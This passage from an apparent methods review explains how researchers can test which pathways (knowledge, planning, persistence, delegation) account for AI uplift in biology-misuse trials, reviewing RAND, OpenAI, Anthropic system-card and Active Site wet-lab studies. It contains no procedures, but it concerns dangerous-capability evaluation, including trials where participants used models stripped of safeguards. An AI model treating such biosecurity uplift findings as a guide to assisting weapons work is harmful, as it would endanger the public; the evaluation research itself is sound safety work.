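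A study by Knoch and colleagues (2006) illustrates both assumptions. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers even though accepting would earn them money. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a brain region that they suspected controls this choice. Every participant wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was active, so the consistency assumption was fairly credible. But altering the brain activity had less effect when the offer was fair, which led Imai and colleagues to doubt the assumption of no interaction.

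### The crossover design

In the crossover design, researchers try to observe the combination that natural effects depend on, such as having the assistant but only the knowledge a person would have had without it. They randomize the order in which each person gets the two conditions. In the first period, they measure the mediator and the outcome as usual. In the second, they switch each person to the other condition while holding the mediator at its first-period level.

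Someone who began with the internet alone would then get the assistant but keep their earlier level of knowledge. If 60 per cent of people succeed when they begin with the assistant, and 52.5 per cent succeed when they get it second with their knowledge held at its earlier level, the indirect effect through knowledge is 7.5 percentage points. Researchers don't have to assume that knowledge has the same effect with and without the assistant.

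They do have to assume consistency, at least on average, and that the first period has no effect on the second. A repair trial would almost certainly violate the second assumption, because anyone who has already worked on slipping gears has had some practice. Holding knowledge constant is easier for people who start with the assistant and then lose it, since they keep what they learned, but they also keep the practice. Researchers can partly check for this carry-over by not manipulating the mediator for some people in the second period. If there is no carry-over, these people should do about as well as those who had the same condition in the first period. Imai and colleagues show that if carry-over is possible, the second period adds no information beyond what a single experiment would provide.

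They illustrate the design with a study of hiring by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers invented résumés with typically white or African American names. Résumés with white names received more invitations to interview. Researchers control every word of a résumé, so they can easily change the name while holding the applicant's apparent qualifications constant, but they don't have this control over what a participant knows or feels.

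In the crossover trial that Robins and Greenland analysed, researchers would randomize both the exposure and the intervention on the mediator in each period. They could separate the effects only by also assuming that no effect ran in opposite directions for different people.

### Encouragement designs

Researchers can rarely set an emotion or a belief to an exact level, but they may be able to influence it. In an encouragement design, they randomize access and then randomly encourage some people towards a particular level of the mediator. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) outlines a version with six groups. Among people with the treatment and among those without it, one group is encouraged to raise the mediator, one is encouraged to lower it, and one receives no encouragement. For the immigration experiment, Imai suggests using autobiographical writing tasks to encourage anxiety.

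The encouragement design relies on the same assumptions as instrumental variables, a method common in economics. The encouragement must affect the outcome only by changing the mediator, and no participant may respond by doing the opposite of what is encouraged. A subtle encouragement is more likely than a forceful one to meet the first condition. If the encouragement works on everybody, the design becomes the parallel design.

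Encouragement usually works on only some people, whom statisticians call compliers, and the estimate applies only to them. In the bicycle trial, a few encouraging words might persuade some riders to keep trying after a first failure, but an AI assistant might persuade different riders. The estimated effect of persistence could then be wrong for the riders an assistant would persuade, even if it is right for those who responded to the encouraging words.

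### Fixing the mediator or varying the help

A developer may not need the indirect effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide for social scientists, says that knowing a mechanism helps people find other ways to cause or avoid an outcome and predict which populations it will affect. Researchers can sometimes answer such practical questions by fixing the mediator at one level for everyone and randomizing access. The difference between the groups is then the controlled direct effect. In a survey about a rising nuclear power, for example, they could tell all respondents that the country is threatening instead of relying on what respondents happen to believe, which Acharya and colleagues warn against.

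Suppose everyone in the bicycle trial gets a handout with the same facts about gears. If 55% then succeed without the assistant and 65% succeed with it, the controlled direct effect is 10 points, half the assistant's original advantage. Researchers don't have to assume anything about diligence to estimate this effect, but people do have to read and understand the handout. The other 10 points of the original advantage aren't necessarily the indirect effect, because the facts and the assistant may interact.

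The level at which a trial fixes knowledge also matters. A handout fixes it at a high level, but a developer who plans to filter facts out of a model wants to know what happens when knowledge is low. In the earlier example about persistence, the results of a trial at one level would have been a poor predictor of the results at the other.

Researchers can also vary the assistant instead of the mediator. They might give participants an assistant that only answers factual questions, one that only helps diagnose faults, one that does both, or no assistant. In this factorial design, random assignment is enough to estimate what each kind of help adds. To detect delegation, researchers could add a fifth condition, recommended by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which the AI system works alone.

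Such a trial tests a feature of the assistant, which isn't quite the same as testing a pathway in the person, because one kind of help can work through several pathways. Imai and colleagues similarly explain that randomizing both a treatment and a mediator can show that the two interact, but not that the treatment works through the mediator. The distinction may not matter to a developer, since it can change only the features.

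### Objections to experiments on mediators

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that experiments on mediators improve on nonexperimental data but leave three problems unsolved. An intervention meant for one mediator may change others. It also reveals the mediator's effect only among people who respond to the intervention. Finally, people differ in how access affects the mediator and in how the mediator affects the outcome, so averages can mislead, as they did in the causal chain.

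Imai and colleagues agree that manipulating the mediator is not a general solution, but they don't think it is useless. Researchers can make the intervention subtle, or hide it as Knoch and colleagues did. If an estimate applies only to compliers, they can say so. They can also group people by traits measured in advance, calculate the range of answers the design allows, and test how much the result would change if an assumption failed.

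These replies are persuasive when researchers can isolate the mediator. In an uplift trial, the first threat is particularly serious because knowledge, planning and confidence are closely connected. A gentler intervention reduces the problem but changes fewer people's behaviour, which makes the effect harder to detect.

### How many participants a pathway needs

An indirect effect has two links, one from access to the mediator and one from the mediator to the outcome, and researchers need evidence for both. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting each link has only about a 64 per cent chance of detecting both, if the two chances are roughly independent.

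The first link may also be weaker than the total effect. Researchers need about 190 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in repairs from 40 to 60 in a hundred, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If the assistant raises quiz passes only from 45 to 55 in a hundred, they need nearly 780 people to detect that link.

Encouragement designs can require even larger samples. If encouragement changes the mediator in one person in five, its effect on the average outcome is a fifth of what it would be if everyone responded. To estimate that smaller effect with the same relative precision, researchers must cut the error to a fifth, which takes about 25 times as many people.

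*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to plan for about four times the sample to test an interaction as to test a main effect. In a factorial trial with N people and outcome variance σ², comparing one half of the sample with the other gives an estimate with variance 4σ²/N. Testing whether the effect of one kind of help depends on another requires comparing four quarters, which raises the variance to 16σ²/N. The fourfold rule assumes that the interaction is as large as the main effect. If it is half as large, researchers need sixteen times the sample.

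The same guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations where earlier evidence is lacking. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at that threshold requires about 330 to 590 people in an ordinary two-group trial, and about 1,300 to 2,400 if the effect is an interaction. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had more than 1,000 participants. A trial of the median size, 110 participants, would have a 57 per cent chance of detecting the 20-point effect in the bicycle example at the usual threshold, and about a 25 per cent chance at the stricter one.

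Most existing uplift studies are too small to show how much of a moderate total effect comes from each pathway. Researchers could recruit far more people for a simpler task, but they may then learn less about the difficult task that motivated the study. For laboratory work, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for describing a few participants closely instead.

### What the guidance for AI trials asks for

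Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concern pathways. Under guideline 24, researchers should state before collecting data how they expect AI to change the outcome. They should trace the route from a feature of the AI system, through how people use the system and an intermediate process, to the outcome. They should also list the ways the route could fail, such as people not using the system, passing on its errors or making less effort, and say how they would recognise each one. According to the guidelines, researchers can't interpret a null result without such a plan. A plan also makes it harder to choose a preferred mediator after seeing the data.

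Under Guideline 33, researchers should measure participants' traits before randomization, including experience with AI, skill at the task, self-efficacy and motivation. They can use these measurements to study moderators and to make some of the adjustments that a mediation analysis requires.

The guidelines are less helpful on effort. They recommend that researchers log active time, AI queries and revisions, and report results with and without controls for time. The stated reason is that AI access may increase motivation and so confound estimates of AI's effect on capability. But if AI makes people try harder, effort is a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of the effect of access. Comparing the two results is then a mediation analysis, and it depends on the same assumption about hidden traits as any other.

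An appendix sets out which claims each kind of evidence can support. A randomized trial may show that AI access caused a difference, but researchers should not claim to know the mechanism unless they have tested it with "mediator designs or process measures". This rule is a useful limit on loose explanations, but it is lenient about process measures. Researchers who add one, such as a quiz or a count of attempts, still have only the single-experiment design unless they also intervene on the process.

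A process measure can still count strongly against a pathway. Random assignment does identify the effect of access on the measure, so if access leaves everyone's knowledge unchanged, knowledge can't explain the uplift. Wiles and colleagues tested consultants after taking ChatGPT away, and the results counted against lasting knowledge as an explanation. An average effect of zero doesn't prove that nobody's knowledge changed, since some people may have learned more and others less.

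The guidelines also recommend screen recordings, chat logs, interviews and asking people to think aloud, partly to find unexpected mechanisms. Several interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that uplift studies produce unusually rich interaction logs. But chat logs exist only for the AI group, and mediation analysis needs a comparable measurement of the mediator in both groups. Screen recordings or short tests at fixed times could provide one.

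The guidelines draw on long-established methods from medicine, economics and psychology, but their developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials. They also acknowledge that some research teams may find the guidelines too demanding.

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners in the summer of 2025 and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company. Six of the studies the interviewees discussed dealt mainly with biology, and seven aimed in some way to assess misuse. The interviewees described nine challenges, two of which directly affect tests of pathways. Researchers have to restrict a task to a few of the ways someone might complete it, and one interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. AI models can also change during a study. Another interviewee had noticed what appeared to be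 the same model refusing many more requests after an update. If the kind of help changes partway through, the estimate of each pathway's share combines the effects of two different assistants.

The remedies interviewees proposed included fixed model versions and separate measurements for each part of a task. Separate measurements can show where people got stuck, which a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show. If AI helps people only when they diagnose a fault, that supports the planning pathway, though the assistant may instead have helped by supplying a fact.

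*STREAM (ChemBio)* was written for benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on reporting uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the task and measurements, whom they recruited, what the sample was large enough to show and how well participants followed the rules. It also recommends reporting participants' experience with AI, any training they received, and which models, tools and safeguards the study used.

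Training and pay could change which pathway appears to explain the uplift. If only the AI group is trained to use AI, the training may also teach participants something about the task, and researchers would then credit the assistant with knowledge that came from the trainer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests training both groups. It also recommends pay and bonuses that make participants about as motivated as the determined people in the threat scenario. This makes the total effect more realistic for such people, but it leaves the assistant less room to increase effort. A trial that pays participants well could therefore find almost no effect through motivation, even if the assistant would make a difference to someone who was hesitant to begin.

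## Biology trials with questions and written plans

In most biology uplift trials, participants produce written work, either answers to questions or a plan for experts to mark. These trials are cheaper and safer to run than laboratory studies. But an AI system can produce written work by itself, so participants can delegate more to it than they could in a physical task.

### Two trials from 2024

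In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three people to plan a fictional attack. They wrote four scenarios and gave each one to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different language model as well. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable each plan was.

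Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans had serious flaws with or without AI. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help, because a comparison of four teams with four others will usually miss any difference smaller than about two standard deviations. The results also don't show how AI might help, because a single score for workability covers the facts in a plan, the order of its steps and any text copied from the model. Working in teams can also hide an effect, since a teammate may already know what the AI would have supplied.

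OpenAI used more detailed scores in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks. OpenAI measured accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out), innovation, the time taken, and how difficult participants found each task.

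On ten-point scales, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI judged none of these differences statistically significant and found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. A trial with 25 people in each arm has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

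The separate scores for accuracy and completeness are an early, partial breakdown of what AI changed. Accuracy, as OpenAI defined it, is closer to planning, and completeness is closer to knowledge. The experts' two scores rose by almost the same amount, whereas completeness might have risen more if GPT-4 had mainly supplied missing details. That doesn't rule out the knowledge pathway, because one long chatbot answer can contain both the steps and the details. OpenAI found no clear change in how long participants took. People who delegate a task should finish sooner, and people who feel encouraged may work for longer, so this is mild evidence against both delegation and encouragement, unless the two effects cancelled out.

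### Novices and difficult biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with later models. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do either with the internet alone or with access to several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Six sets consisted of questions, mostly multiple choice, with a limit of 1.5 to 6 hours for each task. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, worked through these over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other two sets were coding and design exercises with limits of 5 and 13 hours. For these, the researchers recruited 47 people with technical backgrounds and assigned each to one condition.

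The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The effect is large on either measure, though novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong.

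On the Virology Capabilities Test, in which people troubleshoot laboratory problems described in text, novices averaged 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI. On a similar test about human pathogens, they averaged 10.4 and 41.3 per cent. Experts without AI had scored lower than the novices with AI on both tests, at 22.2 and 31.0 per cent, but they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. On a third test, about molecular biology techniques, the experts scored 32.5 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent.

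The study's task allocation implies that its ten non-technical participants gave about 390 answers. That is enough to compare the two conditions, but the result depends heavily on how typical those ten people were. Some of the study's participants already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

Novices showed no gain from AI on the 13-hour design task, averaging 53.4 per cent against the control group's 58.2 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper and time to study it, and they suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the relevant literature. The exercise resembles the version of the bicycle trial in which everyone gets a handout, and it suggests that AI helped on other tasks largely by finding information. The comparison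 is loose, though, because nobody did the same task without the paper, only about 15 people took part, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

### When AI alone scores higher

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without human users, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for detecting delegation.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
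| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

On the molecular biology test, the novices scored roughly half as well as the models did on their own. If they had copied a model's answers, they should have scored about as well as it did. The models could evidently do much of the work, but the novices missed a good part of the benefit. They may have asked poor questions, chosen a weaker model or rejected correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. This is consistent with novices rejecting correct answers, although people may also defer more when an answer is clear and correct.

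The participants' notes suggest that they delegated some work to AI and did some themselves. About 80 per cent of those with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions, and 83 per cent tried to verify what it told them. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices often have no good way to tell which answer is right when models disagree, so checking can hinder them as well as help.

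Because of this gap, the total effect may understate what people could achieve by using the same models more skilfully. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use AI, even if the models stayed the same.

Humanity's Last Exam is the one clear case where people working with models seem to have done better than the models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful on less structured questions. But some participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The models working alone received a single prompt and had no chance to find the posted questions. With only 18 tasks and one participant for each, the result is too uncertain to show that people and AI do better together.

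Zhang and colleagues also asked participants which kind of AI help was most useful. Explanations of concepts made up 35 per cent of responses, finding information 25 per cent and detecting errors only 12 per cent. The researchers then used language models to label the participants' notes without knowing who had had AI. By their estimate, access raised the share of responses that showed a major error being corrected by 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67. They infer that error correction may explain the better scores more than explanations or information do, which would make the planning pathway more important than participants believed.

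The evidence for that inference is thin. The same labelling showed increases of 21 points in explanations of mechanisms and 18 points in planning, so error correction was not the only thing that changed. The 37-point estimate is also hard to reconcile with the study's simple counts, in which only 17 per cent of participants with AI showed a major correction. Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how access affected error correction, not whether error correction improved scores.

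The study offers some evidence on persistence. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes and could stop once they were no longer making progress. Scores in the AI group rose over time on most tests, while scores in the control group, which used a search engine, hardly changed. This suggests that an AI that only persuaded people to keep searching would have added little. Persistence could still have mattered in combination with the AI's other help. Participants with AI were also more confident at every checkpoint, though perhaps only because they had found a plausible answer.

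### From better answers to greater ability

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI is enlarging the pool of people who can complete such tasks on a computer. Their results support this for people who have AI available. Unlike Wiles and colleagues, who retested their consultants without AI, they didn't retest participants without it, so their study offers no evidence that novices became better biologists.

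That may not matter much for misuse, since an attacker could keep using the assistant while working. It matters more if the assistant makes mistakes, because someone who has learned the subject may notice an error that someone who has only collected answers will repeat. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure this difference, since both people get the same mark for the same answer.

The gap between answering a question about laboratory work and doing the work is larger. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to the planning pathway, since its questions are about why experiments fail. But the person who wrote each question had already observed the failure, decided which details were relevant and listed the possible answers. A beginner at the bench has to do all of that before an assistant can help. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise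 and tacit technical knowledge". Their results are good evidence about expertise that people can put into words, but not about tacit knowledge, and they call the transfer to physical laboratories an open question. Novices with AI did not gain the expected advantage in the eight-week laboratory trial, which used models from the same year.

### Why a written plan mixes knowledge with planning

Writing a plan demands more than answering a multiple-choice question, because the writer has to choose an approach, put the steps in order and supply the details each step needs. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, in *Long-Form Tasks*, describe an automated test that the AI Safety Institute developed for this reason. They argue that short questions measure what a model knows but not whether it can plan well enough to guide someone through an experiment. The test involves no human participants. A model writes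 full instructions for a scientific task, and other language models mark them using a scheme written by experts.

The main mark runs from 0 to 10 and estimates how likely the instructions are to work. To reach a level, a plan must meet every requirement of that level and of all the levels below it. A plan that scores under 5 lacks something essential. A well-organised plan can therefore score low because it lacks one fact, and so can a plan full of correct facts that lacks one step. Pencharz and colleagues give the example of two plans that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With it, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. The institute therefore adds a second mark that awards points for each useful item. This mark separates the two plans but still combines facts and steps in a single total.

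Pencharz and colleagues also varied how much information the models had. Each model wrote plans for a harmless task in plant genetics, working from memory, with a web search, or with a set of relevant papers chosen by experts. The extra information made no significant difference to OpenAI's o1-preview, and the automatic markers judged 86 per cent of its plans feasible. The papers improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated chance of success by 30 per cent. Missing information was apparently limiting Claude but not o1-preview, and two people could differ in the same way.

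The marks are uncertain, because human experts downgraded more than 70 per cent of a small sample of plans that had been marked feasible automatically. The most common reason was that the plan named a generic item where the marking scheme required a specific one. Pencharz and colleagues say it isn't obvious how much this omission would matter in practice. A few such marking decisions could change the size of a measured uplift and whether it appears to come from knowledge or from planning.

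A written plan also measures only part of how AI could help with planning. The writer can anticipate problems but doesn't have to respond to an experiment that has failed. Pencharz and colleagues consider this kind of troubleshooting a likely bottleneck and doubt that written tasks are a good proxy for help in a laboratory.

### Plan-writing trials in system cards

AI companies publish much of their own evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Based on these and other tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies of this kind for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

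In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more demanding trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or defence work had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. They used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 possible "critical failures", each enough to make the whole procedure fail.

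| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Another six biologists, the control group, had only the internet. Anthropic says the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's, but its written results don't include the control group's average or a confidence interval. The Opus 4.5 group came from an earlier trial with its own control group of 11, and its members could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. That may be why they did better than people with the newer Opus 4.6. Chance is also a plausible reason, because the groups had only ten people each.

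Nobody in the trial wrote a protocol that would have worked, and the best still had two critical failures. The AI improved the average score but didn't lead to any more successes. If a writer were equally likely to make each of the 18 errors, and the errors were independent, an average of 6.6 failures would imply about 3 complete protocols in 10,000, and an average of 4.3 would imply about 7 in 1,000. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. At an average of 1.8, about 15 per cent of protocols would be complete. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a modest further improvement in the average could produce a sudden rise in success.

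The five runs without a human user are the trial's best evidence about pathways. Anthropic placed them between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists who had the same model, so the AI alone did at least as well as a typical biologist using it. Delegation could therefore account for all of the improvement over the internet-only group. The biologists may also have learned a great deal or planned more carefully, but Anthropic reports no measurement of either. It also doesn't say how it assigned people to groups or whether the graders knew which group each protocol came from. Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

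### Exercises without a control group

Anthropic's later exercises focus instead on whether a model can replace the few specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. The company already treats its strongest models as possibly able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. The later exercises have mostly used small groups in which everyone has the model, with experts judging the results.

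For Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic scenario. Graders had to decide from the finished document how much the model had contributed, and they found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a similar exercise with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. A parallel chemistry exercise did include a comparison, between seven chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but doesn't give the scores.

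Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may get this impression because they don't recognise errors outside their own field. If so, asking people how much an AI taught them will exaggerate its contribution to their knowledge, most of all among those who know least.

Anthropic also set teams the beneficial task of designing a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

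The exercise can't establish that AI closed the gap between generalists and specialists, which would be striking evidence for the knowledge pathway. If the six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. And because every team had the model, nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Researchers would also need to test specialists and generalists working without AI.

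When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the order was reversed. That model's card (September 2026) reports that two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The specialists could still spot technical problems that the model had missed. In other tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors forward. Prior knowledge may therefore change the effect of AI assistance in two opposing ways, because people who know less have more to gain from correct information but are less able to catch mistakes.

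Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across its biological and chemical evaluations. The latest results come from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 people said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of experts on the viruses.

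These estimates describe how much work the model saved, not whether it enabled people to do something new. They also depend heavily on the task. Graders estimated that Mythos 5 saved 72.5 working days in the crop exercise, nearly five times the estimate for the more capable Mythos 5.2. With an internet-only group for comparison, researchers could measure the savings instead of estimating them, but controlled trials may become less common. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold, but isn't convinced that this approach would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

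## Biology trials at the laboratory bench

Only a trial in a real laboratory can show how far a good plan takes a beginner. Such trials are rare. Most earlier public ones were brief or had ten participants or fewer, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the largest so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

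### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

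Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks: micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. The researchers call the middle three the core sequence, because someone reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could make anything dangerous.

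Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI (5.2 per cent of that group) and five without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

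The table sets the results beside the rates that the researchers assumed when they planned the trial.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Assumed: internet alone | Assumed: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 53% | 58% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | – | – |
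| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, but the researchers tested only for a benefit and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80 per cent against 63) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because attendance came after random assignment, so the two groups of regular attenders may differ in ways that the original groups did not.

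Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for each task's difficulty and each person's ability. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that it is above 1. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, even though fewer people finished with AI, because the model also takes account of the AI group's better results on the separate tasks.

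The researchers added this analysis after they had planned the trial, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance, but it is the most informative summary of the results. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, may not have helped at all, and are very unlikely to have tripled their chances.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers chose a sample size that would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference they expected. Given how few people in the control group finished, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, so the trial would probably not have detected it if AI had nearly doubled the number of finishers. Researchers would need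 roughly 700 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of that size with the same kind of test.

A participant had to pass all three core tasks to count as a success, so a low pass rate on any of them limited the overall success rate. In its public summary of the trial, Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change the result when only about 6 per cent succeed. Differences are easier to detect on a task that about half the participants pass, such as cell culture, though passing one task is weaker evidence of whether someone could complete the whole sequence.

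Experts also expected more people to finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists 30 and 40 per cent.

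The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates. But their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. They seem to have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent once the forecasters knew the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The forecasters were right not to change their minds much about AI, since the trial had a poor chance of detecting a moderate effect. It was more informative about how rarely novices succeed at all.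 In a post by one of the researchers who led the trial, METR counts that baseline success rate among the trial's main contributions, because experts had previously disagreed about it.

### Progress short of completion

Most participants made some progress without finishing. To measure this progress, the researchers divided the four tasks that followed micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 out of 17, and the three core tasks have 17 steps.

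The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three. If a few more people in the AI group begin a task, that group can stay ahead at every later step even if AI gives no further help. A fairer test treats the furthest step each person reached as a single result. When the researchers did this, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81 to 96 per cent across the tasks.

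The researchers had also registered one intermediate milestone for each task in advance. More people in the AI group reached the milestone in cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, though none of the differences was significant. In virus production, 13 per cent of each group reached it.

AI users were also faster at some tasks. In cell culture they succeeded about six days sooner on average, but this partly reflects their higher pass rate, because the average counts people who never succeeded as taking the full eight weeks. The median AI user needed three attempts in cell culture and five in micropipetting, compared with four and eight for people without AI.

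### Clues about the pathways

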